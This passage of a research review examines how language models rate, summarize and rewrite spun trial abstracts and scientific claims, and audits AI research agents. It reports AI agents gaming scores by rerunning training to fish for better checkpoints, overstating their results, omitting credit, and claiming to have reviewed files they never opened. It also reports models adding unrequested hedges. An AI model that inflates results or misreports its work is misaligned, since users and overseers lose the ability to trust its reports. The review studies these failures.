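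A gap also can't show whether a model rated the original abstracts too high or the rewritten ones too low, because nobody established a correct score for each treatment. A small gap doesn't prove that a model's ratings are good, since a model that gave every abstract a 5 would have a gap of zero. BioMedGPT 7B, which had the smallest gap, sometimes failed to give a valid score.

### Why a model that can detect spin still falls for it

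Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin almost perfectly but still rated treatments 2.50 points higher when the abstract contained it. The six models that detected spin with over 80% accuracy generally rated treatments higher when it was present, and it affected their ratings more than the clinicians'.

This is probably because the models did the two tasks separately. The rating prompt did not mention spin and required a number straight away, so nothing led the models to check the conclusion against the results. Similarly, people reading a page for its content miss spelling mistakes they would catch if asked to proofread it. This explanation is an inference from how the models responded to different prompts, since Yun and colleagues did not examine what happens inside them.

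For anyone choosing a model to summarize or assess research, a high score on a spin-detection test is not evidence that the model will allow for spin in those tasks.

### Plain-language summaries

For the third task, the models had to summarize each abstract so that a ten- or eleven-year-old could understand it. Three of the models then rated all the summaries using the same five questions. The table compares how much spin changed these three models' ratings of benefit for the abstracts and for the summaries.

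| Judge | Gap for abstracts | Gap for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

By this measure, nearly all of the spin survived in the summaries. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote in its summary of a leukaemia abstract with spin that the treatment "didn't really change how long the kids lived", but added that girls did better on it than boys and that it was "a good thing for survival". Given the version without spin, the same model wrote that the treatment "wasn't better than the regular medicine".

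Yun and colleagues leave open whether models also amplify spin, and their method makes this hard to find out. If simplifying an abstract always made the treatment sound one point better, the rating might rise from 3 to 4 for the version without spin and from 6 to 7 for the version with spin, but the gap would still be 3.

The judges were also a questionable choice. The team picked them for their skill at detecting spin, but spin had swayed all three when they rated the abstracts. Given the 2019 trials of news stories, a sizeable effect on patients is plausible, but these ratings can't confirm it.

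### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried telling the models whether each abstract contained spin, using either the correct label or the model's own earlier answer. They also tried a detect-then-judge prompt, in which the model first labels the abstract as containing spin or not and then rates the treatment in the same response. A language model generates each word based partly on the words it has already written, so a "yes" at the start can affect the rating that follows.

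| Gap in rated benefit | Original prompt | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.57 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

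Detect-then-judge prompting reduced the gap in all 22 models and brought five below the clinicians' 0.71. It takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth adding to any prompt that asks a model to assess a trial.

It is less clear why the revised prompts work. They also helped models that were bad at detecting spin, and on average, a model's own judgement about spin in the same response helped more than the correct label did. This suggests the prompts may make models more suspicious in general rather than better at weighing evidence. All the revised prompts told the models to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin, and the team didn't test that instruction alone. For the cervical trial, GPT-4o mini's rating of the original abstract fell from 7 to 4, while its rating of the rewritten version fell from 3 to 2. AlpaCare 7B overcorrected and rated treatments lower when the abstract contained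 spin.

Every trial in the set had a nonsignificant main result, so the scoring could not penalize a model for being too harsh. Someone should test the prompt on honest abstracts of successful trials before relying on it, to find out whether it makes models underrate treatments that work.

### A test on 150 more abstracts

Because thirty pairs from one field are a small basis for a claim about medical research, Yun and colleagues added 150 abstracts in which earlier auditors had found spin, taken from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. This time GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, following the instructions from 2014.

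| | 30 cancer pairs | 150 further pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection accuracy | 67% | 60% |
| Best detection accuracy | 97% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 77% (GPT-4o mini) |
| Average gap in rated benefit | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Gap with the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Gap with the model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Gap for summaries, by judge | 2.47 to 4.32 | 0.80 to 1.70 |

All the effects were weaker than with the cancer abstracts. Detect-then-judge prompting helped less, and a model's own label no longer helped.

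Yun and colleagues think the rewriting is the likely cause. If GPT-4o left some spin in its versions, the gap would shrink, and a model that correctly noticed the remaining spin would be penalized for it. GPT-4o also apparently worked from the abstracts alone, so it could soften a conclusion but couldn't add omitted results, whereas the 2014 team added the death rates from the breast cancer trial. The gap of 1.99 may therefore be closer to the effect of wording alone, while the gap of 3.38 also includes the effect of different evidence. The spin in the new abstracts may also have been milder. No clinicians rated these pairs, so they can't be used to compare models with humans, but they make it unlikely that the effect is limited to cancer research.

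### Evidence from newer models

All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Many current models reason before answering, which could have an effect similar to detect-then-judge prompting. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this possibility, though neither measures spin.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap between recognizing a problem and allowing for it in GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on. Researchers often publish several papers about one trial, and these papers don't independently confirm each other. For each of three medical claims, the team asked GPT-5.5 which of two further papers came from a separate trial, and it was right in all ten attempts. When the team asked it in separate conversations to weigh the evidence, it counted the paper from the same trial as independent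 support in all five attempts. An instruction to group papers by trial removed the error in two further cases. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the error is, but they show that reasoning before answering doesn't always prevent it.

The wording of a question can also sway newer models when the evidence stays the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sets of trial abstracts and asked either whether a treatment works or whether it doesn't. Answers to the positive and negative questions reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the positive question. The framing therefore had a real but small effect, and chance variation between answers mattered far more. Neither result shows how far a spun abstract would move these models, but repeating the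 2025 experiment on them would take few resources.

### How reliable automated detection is

Software can now pick out trial abstracts that deserve a closer look, but it makes too many mistakes to judge them without a person checking. James and colleagues likewise recommend using their overstatement scores to pick out conference papers for a person to check.

*Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) reports the best accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, given a prompt that defined spin and listed types of it, judged the same 60 cancer abstracts four times each. It flagged all of the abstracts with spin and 9% of those without it. That error rate matters when spin is uncommon. If 200 of 1,000 abstracts contained spin, the model would flag all 200 along with 72 others, so about a quarter of its warnings would be false.

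Perlis then ran the model on abstracts from three leading psychiatry journals, where it flagged spin in 43.5% of the 529 that reported randomized trials. That is about twice the higher of the two rates that Chiu and colleagues found for trials regardless of their results. Psychiatry may have more spin, or the definition may have been broader. The model may also produce more false positives outside the set used to test it, and nobody checked its labels for the psychiatry abstracts against human ones.

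*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses a model's susceptibility to spin to detect it. The model judges whether a trial met its primary outcome, first from the abstract's conclusion alone and then from the full abstract. If it answers "yes" the first time and correctly answers "no" the second, the conclusion may be misleading. The test covered 250 cancer trials, 104 of which had failed to meet their primary outcome.

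OpenAI's o1, the best of the three models tested, judged 92% of the trials correctly from the conclusion alone and 97% from the full abstract. Ten failed trials were classified as successful when o1 was given only their conclusions. Six of those conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one didn't distinguish primary from secondary outcomes. The other two stated clearly which treatment had done better, but o1 misidentified the comparison treatment as the one being tested.

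Eight useful warnings out of ten is a good rate, though only one person judged them. But the method probably misses a lot. The eight are 8% of the failed trials, whereas the 2019 oncology audit found spin in 37% of its abstracts. Some of that difference comes from the choice of journals and criteria. The method also catches only conclusions that hide the failure completely, so it misses cases where authors admit that a trial missed its main goal but still oversell the treatment.

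The published rates imply that o1 mistook only about three of the 104 failed trials for successes when it had the whole abstract. Asking a model whether a trial met its primary outcome, which the abstract usually reports, may therefore be safer than asking whether the treatment would benefit patients.

Ajdovec and colleagues tested only one step in detecting spin, deciding whether a reported outcome matches the planned one. This can take medical knowledge, such as knowing that "GDS scores" measure depression. Three small downloadable models voted on 2,496 pairs of outcomes, and their vote was correct for 90% of them. Answering "different" every time would have scored 79%, because most of the pairs didn't match.

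Errors at this step would add up in a complete system. The published figures imply that the vote missed about 21% of true matches and wrongly matched about 7% of the pairs that differed. If a paper dropped its planned outcome and reported five others, and the errors were independent, the system would have a 30% chance (1 − 0.93⁵) of making at least one false match and therefore missing the switch. About one in ten of the models' explanations also contained invented content. Older BERT models trained specifically for the task scored about ten points higher on a combined measure of missed and false matches, although their data included duplicates, which made the task easier.

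Larger models did better on a related task. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini compare the outcomes that researchers registered before a trial with those in the latest version of the registration. The combined system caught 97% of the outcomes that had changed, and 95% of its warnings were correct. But 84% of the outcomes had changed, so most warnings would be correct even if made at random. Judging by these figures, the system wrongly flagged about a quarter of the unchanged outcomes. The human raters could also see a model's answer while making their judgements, which may have raised the agreement between them.

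Access to a registry matters because a detector that reads only the abstract can't detect what the researchers left out. Full reports only partly solve this. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) found that models checking trial reports against the CONSORT standards were good at finding information that was present but poor at detecting omissions and flawed methods. A registry at least gives the software a list of planned outcomes, and Ying and colleagues' comparison costs between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model. A person still has to decide whether a change to those outcomes was justified, because the system doesn't check whether the researchers made it before or after seeing the data.

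## When models strengthen or weaken claims in rewriting

Unlike a summary, a paraphrase or a polished paragraph doesn't have to leave anything out, so every claim in it should stay as strong as it was in the original. Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models preserve that strength and found errors in opposite directions. In one, most models made claims sound more certain. In the other, recent GPT models weakened authors' claims and sometimes withdrew them.

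### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied certainty distortion, a change in how confidently a text expresses a claim when a model rewrites it and should keep the meaning. If c is the certainty of a text on a scale from 0 to 1, the shift is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. It combines increases and decreases, which the team also counted separately. In one increase, a paper stated that the happiness from having a child "may be strongest" the first time, and a Gemini model's paraphrase changed this to "is strongest".

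The team couldn't measure c directly from a text, so it had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two versions without labeling which was the original. The model chose one of five answers, from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the team counted contradictory answers as no change.

To check this judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. Their agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's answers matched the group average better than a typical person's did (rank correlations of 0.47 versus 0.34), so the model is a reasonable substitute for one human annotator.

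However, a rank correlation shows only that the judge and the group put the pairs in a similar order. The judge could still report a slight difference where most people see none, which would raise the distortion rate. An early version of the judge, with three possible answers, reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs written to be equally certain. Nine of the 13 reported shifts were increases, though some of those pairs may really have differed a little.

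### How often certainty changed

Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences in the style of a *New York Times* journalist and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

| Rewrites with changed certainty (%) | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
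|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The study's abstract reports that distortion affects "up to 75%" of outputs. That is the highest of twenty figures. It comes from the news task, which invites changes in tone, and it includes even slight shifts. When the team counted only the pairs the judge called clearly different, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%.

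The evidence is stronger for the direction of the errors than for their frequency. Three of the five models raised the certainty of scientific sentences 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two did each about equally often. With the X-ray sentences, four of the five raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In the news task, four of the five also made more clear increases than clear decreases.

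Part of the increase came from shortening, since "may" and "the evidence suggests" are easy to cut. But several models still raised certainty in about half of their news rewrites when the length changed by no more than one word. A stronger verb can raise certainty without adding length. In one original, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's version began "Scientists have discovered". The same judge found that human journalists had also changed the certainty in 23.9% of real news sentences about the same findings, though they had different instructions and may have known more about the research.

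In a smaller test, which is the most relevant to abstracts, the models paraphrased 500 whole abstracts or summarized each in a sentence. Certainty changed in 15 to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The judge had to match the claims in the two texts before comparing them, and nobody has checked that procedure against human readers.

### Five rewrites in a row

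Text often passes through a model more than once, so Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. Nearly all the change in scientific sentences came in the first rewrite, but changes in X-ray sentences kept accumulating. Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed about the same. In one chain, the wording about a little fluid around the lungs went from "could be" to "may be present" to "are present".

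If each rewrite had an independent 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty, and no later rewrite lowered it again, 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of sentences would sound more certain after five rewrites. The actual share was 40%, which suggests that some sentences are much more likely to be strengthened than others. This makes sense because the team picked half of the X-ray sentences for sounding uncertain and half for sounding certain, and a sentence like "the right lung is clear" has little room to become more certain.

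The X-ray reports also contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific sentences. A scientific sentence with one hedge may lose it in the first rewrite, leaving none for later rewrites to remove. This explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it.

### Revisions that weaken claims

Liao and colleagues gave twelve models 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that had appeared online before ChatGPT was released. They asked the models to revise each paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review". The models saw only the paragraph and a phrase describing its place in the paper.

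A DeepSeek model then counted ungrounded qualifications, sentences that limit or question a claim without support in the original paragraph. It also tracked what happened to each of the authors' 482 claims. A claim was softened if the rewrite made it more tentative or confined it to the tested settings, and retracted if the rewrite described it as false, unproven or true only in a narrower form.

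| Model | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The authors' own paragraphs had 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, while GPT-6 Astra's averaged more than one per paragraph. In one paper, the authors explained that their method did better on certain datasets because they are simpler. GPT-6 Astra replaced this explanation with a statement that the comparisons "do not establish that shorter inputs are inherently easier to interpret".

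When Liao and colleagues changed the request in the last line of the prompt, GPT-6 Astra treated the same paragraphs very differently, as the table shows. These prompts also banned new results and citations, which may be why the retraction rate for peer review is a little lower here than in the main experiment.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
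| Maximize the chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State claims as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

When asked to polish the text, all twelve models also kept ungrounded qualifications at the level of the authors' originals. In the newer GPT models, any request to check the claims led to more of these qualifications, whether or not it mentioned reviewers. Asking for accuracy alone triggered about as many retractions as mentioning peer review, so the mention of review can't be the whole explanation, although naming a reviewer's concerns had the strongest effect.

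Repeated revision widened the difference between models. In a second experiment, each model wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. When the models only polished the text three times, retractions stayed near zero.

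### Whether the caution was justified

A retraction can be an improvement if the authors had claimed too much, so two PhD students compared 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's most heavily qualified rewrites with the full papers. Working separately, they agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. They also agreed that the model had retracted a claim in 18 cases. Both judged 13 of those retractions warranted and one unnecessary, and in none of the 18 cases did both think the paper supported the retracted claim.

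This is fairly good evidence that GPT-6 Astra's retractions mostly corrected overclaims and untested explanations, at least in these papers. It also suggests that the automatic count of retractions is too high. The DeepSeek model labelled 46 of the 58 changes as retractions, but only 28 of the 58 looked like retractions to at least one student. The 7.9% in the main experiment came from the same procedure and may also be too high.

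The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification is true but adds nothing new for a careful reader, often because the authors had already limited the claim. Still, more than a quarter of the qualifications that had no support in the paragraph were reasonable given the whole paper.

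### AI reviewers and human readers

When GPT-6 Astra revised paragraphs to address a reviewer's concerns, two models acting as reviewers scored them an average of 1.2 points out of 10 higher than paragraphs it had only polished. To test whether the qualifications caused the difference, Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the qualifications from 144 revised paragraphs by four models. The scores fell by 0.82 points. Scores fell most where the deletions were longest, so some of the drop may reflect lost content.

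The set-up partly explains the reviewers' preference. They saw only one paragraph and had to judge whether its claims matched the evidence in it. An explanation that the authors defend two pages later would look unsupported, and a qualification would look like good judgement. A reviewer with the whole paper might find the same qualification redundant, as the students often did.

Four other PhD students read 20 paragraphs, half in the polished version and half in the revised one. They rated the revised versions harder to read (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7) and thought the authors sounded less certain (3.38 against 4.35 out of 5). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. Four readers are too few to generalize from, and the drop in apparent certainty is the right result wherever the authors had overclaimed.

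### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the models explain only part of the conflict. Belem and colleagues ran their experiments between March and May 2026 and included no GPT model newer than GPT-5.4, but the strong tendency to add qualifications begins with GPT-5.5. The fall in hedging that Jang and colleagues measured in conference abstracts also predates GPT-5.5, so later abstracts may look different if many authors revise with newer models.

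Both studies tested GPT-5.4, and its results are the best evidence that whether a model raises or lowers certainty also depends on the text and the request. When it rewrote scientific findings as news, it lowered their certainty in 31% of cases and raised it in 15%, which is the same direction that Liao and colleagues found. When it paraphrased X-ray sentences, it raised certainty in 16% of cases and lowered it in 3%.

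The starting texts also differed. Half of the X-ray sentences were deliberately uncertain, whereas Liao and colleagues chose paragraphs in which authors state their contributions or interpret their results. The more tentative a sentence is, the more room there is to strengthen it and the less there is to weaken it, as Belem and colleagues' own results show. Apart from GPT-5.4 nano, the models raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the most tentative scientific sentences and lowered that of 20 to 50% of the most confident ones.

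Liao and colleagues published rates for claims that a model softened, retracted or dropped, but not for claims it strengthened. Their finding that polishing adds no qualifications is therefore compatible with Belem and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing removes hedges. A polished draft with no new caveats could still have lost a "may". Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar, which is another reason not to treat light editing as safe.

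Finally, the studies used different standards for a good rewrite. Belem and colleagues count any departure from the original's certainty as an error. Their measure therefore penalizes a model for toning down an overclaim to fit the evidence, but not for repeating it word for word. Liao and colleagues consulted the papers, so they could separate corrections from needless caution. Nobody has done the equivalent check for increases in certainty. Some of the hedges that models removed may have been unnecessary, though a model cannot determine that from a single sentence.

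An author who wants better prose and unchanged claims can ask for polishing and add an instruction about certainty. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text", the distortion rate for news rewriting fell from 64% to 42% of sentences. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which removed the bias on average. The author still has to check the rewrite, because many sentences still change.

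### The conflict over temperature

Studies conflict on whether lowering the sampling temperature, a common suggestion, makes a model stick to its source. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer overgeneralized summaries at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, increased distortion by 9 to 20% compared with temperature 1, depending on the model. Most of the additional changes made claims more certain.

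Both results can be right, because one team counted broader conclusions, such as generics and statements in the present tense, and the other counted changes in confidence. For example, "The drug may help patients" is in the present tense but still tentative. The teams also used different models, tasks and comparison temperatures.

The way temperature works also allows for both. At temperature 0, a model always uses its favourite word, whether or not that word is faithful to the source. Suppose a model chooses between "may" and "does" in 100 hedged sentences, and at temperature 1 it picks its favourite 73% of the time. If f is the share of sentences in which its favourite is "does", the share that lose their hedge is

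at temperature 1: 0.73f + 0.27(1 − f)

at temperature 0: f

If the model favours "does" in 30 of the sentences, lowering the temperature reduces the number of lost hedges from about 41 to 30. If it favours "does" in 60, the number rises from about 55 to 60. A low temperature therefore helps if the model usually keeps hedges, but makes the losses worse if it usually drops them. Neither team tested this explanation, but it is a reason to test the setting on one's own model and task before relying on it.

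### Checking a rewrite with another model

Since prompts and settings leave many errors, a second model could compare each rewrite with its source. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested how well this works by planting one change in each of 80 passages, such as turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether each altered passage preserved the original meaning. In a second version, one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had first reworded everything except the altered sentence. The table shows how often the judges wrongly approved the passages.

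| Judge | Only the planted change | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Rewording made the same change much easier to miss, but the judges did not always miss it. DeepSeek V4 Flash noted a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" in one passage and still approved it. Most of the errors disappeared when the judges were given the checklist, which told them to look at qualifications, frequency, scope and causal claims, and to reject any change in certainty.

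DeepSeek V4 Flash is also the model Liao and colleagues used to label their rewrites. Its poor result here is less damaging to their study than it looks, because their prompt defined each label in detail, much as the checklist does, and the model caught 97% of the qualifications they planted as a test.

The checklist might also make judges too strict. The only acceptable rewrites in Kaliutau's test were passages with an added heading, and GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 8 of 77 when given the checklist. Nobody yet knows how many good paraphrases it would reject. A simpler safeguard is to show the author each original claim next to its new version, so that they can see a change from "may" to "is" before passing the text on.

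## Research reports written by AI agents

An author who asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph knows what the experiment found and can check the new wording against it. That safeguard is lost when an AI agent (a language model that works through a long task with tools such as a code editor) plans the study, runs the experiments and writes the paper. But the software that runs an agent often saves its code, settings and output, so an auditor can sometimes trace a published claim back to the run it is based on.

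### From experiment log to conclusion

Claim drift is a mismatch between a claim in a research report and the source or experiment said to support it. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues look for three kinds of drift: an agent can misreport what earlier papers found, test something other than the method it describes, or draw a conclusion its experiments don't support. A change of plan isn't drift if the agent updates the description and the conclusion to match.

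One of their cases comes from AI-Scientist-v2, a system that was training neural networks to solve heat equations. Such a network has to satisfy several conditions at once, including the equation itself and the temperatures at the edges. Loss balancing adjusts how much each condition counts during training. The saved runs contain these errors, where lower is better:

| Heat problem | Balancing on | Balancing off | The agent's conclusion |
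|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 0.852 | 0.850 | Balancing helped slightly |
| Two-dimensional | 1.199 | 1.276 | Balancing did harm |
| PINNACLE benchmark | 1.001 | 1.573 | Balancing did harm |

The agent got all three the wrong way round because it had attributed the results obtained without balancing to the version with balancing. A corrected conclusion would still need a warning that four of the six relative errors are above 1. Relative error is the size of the error divided by the size of the true solution, so a network that output zero everywhere would score exactly 1.

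This mistake isn't spin, because it made balancing look worse than it was. If the agent had also swapped the labels in its results table, comparing the abstract with the paper would not have revealed the mistake.

Other cases of drift are ordinary overclaims. XCIENTIST, which Wang and colleagues built, concluded that one part of its heat model was essential on every benchmark because the results collapsed without it. But the agent had skipped training that part instead of removing it. The part's output was still included in the final answer, which could ruin the results whether or not the model needed the part.

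### An audit of four systems

In a June 2026 paper, revised in September, Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with AI-Scientist-v2, EvoScientist and InternAgent-1.5. They used saved records from three tasks: building a memory for language models, forecasting traffic and solving heat equations.

A language model extracted the main conclusions from each system's final outputs, so the claims were not a random sample. It merged duplicates and left out plans, hypotheses and withdrawn claims. For each claim, it then searched the records, within a fixed budget, for evidence on each kind of drift that the wording made possible. It labelled the claim supported, drifted or, if the records didn't settle the question, unverifiable. A program confirmed that the quoted evidence existed and wasn't just a repetition from the report itself.

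The table adds up the published counts for the three tasks. Some claims needed more than one check.

| System | Checks | Supported | Drifted | Unverifiable | Drifted or unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 333 | 3 | 26 | 8% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 54 | 1 | 56 | 51% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 40 | 6 | 65 | 64% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 64 | 7 | 51 | 48% |

The team's main measure, the "audit claim drift rate", is the combined rate in the last column. Confirmed drift was under 1% for both EvoScientist and XCIENTIST, but the measure's name could lead readers to think that EvoScientist's claims drifted six times as often. On two of the tasks, InternAgent-1.5 had a combined rate of 100% for claims about what it had implemented, although the audit confirmed no mismatch in any of the 27 claims. The combined rate mostly measures record-keeping, and Wang and colleagues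 acknowledge in their abstract that most of the difference between systems comes from unverifiable claims.

The team then had GPT-6 Astra recheck the unverifiable claims with web access. It found drift in 34 of the 172 claims from the three rival systems and in one of XCIENTIST's 26. Adding these to the first count gives drift in 1% of checks for XCIENTIST, 8% for EvoScientist, 14% for InternAgent-1.5 and 19% for AI-Scientist-v2.

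These figures may still overstate how well XCIENTIST did. The recheck covered half of the rival systems' results but only 7% of XCIENTIST's, and it didn't correct any claims that the first model had wrongly passed. The team also designed XCIENTIST to keep the kinds of records they looked for in the audit. Each system made its own claims, and some systems' claims may have been harder to support. People reviewed 20 selected labels and changed six, five of them after recovering records that showed the claim was supported. The audit is good evidence that agents often leave too few records for anyone to check their claims, but weak evidence about which system is the most accurate.

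### Two models write up a new training method

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent method by human researchers (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). SDPO has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper.

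On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5's method is 2%, and Owen and Bye describe that method as failing to improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both overstated their results and their originality. They repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score more likely by chance, even if the method did nothing. The transcripts show that both models had identified this as a way to inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol's didn't mention them.

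Both models described in detail new mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO but did not mention the method.

Owen and Bye write that the first two write-ups "weren't directly untrue", and spin in human papers usually isn't either. Even with transcripts, they could not tell how much of the behaviour reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Their subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a broad prediction about AI based on only a few models and one task.

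### Negative results that claimed too much

An agent can also overclaim without hiding anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's versions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

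Some of their reasons, such as confusing prose and a lack of original ideas, had little to do with overclaiming. But a central objection to the second paper was that its conclusion went too far. The agent wanted a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Trial authors make a similar mistake when they treat a nonsignificant result as proof that two treatments are equally good. The mistake may be harder to notice here because a negative result sounds modest.

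An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had warned that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not rule out an advantage, but the agent gave serious criticisms about the same weight as minor ones. In both projects, it tended to answer fundamental criticism by narrowing its claims and adding caveats instead of rethinking its approach. Liao and colleagues found that AI reviewers may reward such caveats, but the human reviewer of the first paper complained that it was "dense and heavily hedged".

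Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results. It had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when its experiments failed. The opposite happened in Epoch AI's test, perhaps because the instructions there were to get a better score, while the instructions here were to write a paper that would survive review. The models also differed, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference.

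The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which could have made them harsher. Blind peer review avoids this problem, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that agent-written papers are easy to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only those accepted.

### Automated checks on claims

Reviewing a paper this thoroughly can take an expert days, so researchers are also building automated checks. But a checking agent can overstate how much it has checked. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 agents review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user. The runs with these misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in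 which the agent opened every file.

*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) divides the writing of a paper among 30 agents to prevent overclaiming. One agent writes a ledger of every claim the data support, and another, the claim auditor, checks each claim in the draft against that ledger and the results.

The auditor was tested on a finished paper in which six claims had been widened beyond the evidence. One change turned "not significant at 20% noise" into "significant at every noise rate". The auditor found all six in each of three attempts. It did worse on five sentences that two people had marked as claiming too much when they read five agent-written papers.

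| Test of the claim auditor | Overclaims found | Acceptable claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted overclaims, three attempts | 18 of 18 | 2 of 57 |
| Real overclaims in five papers | 3 of 5 | 24 of 173 |
| Real overclaims, after a change to the auditor's rules | 4 of 5 | 21 of 173 |

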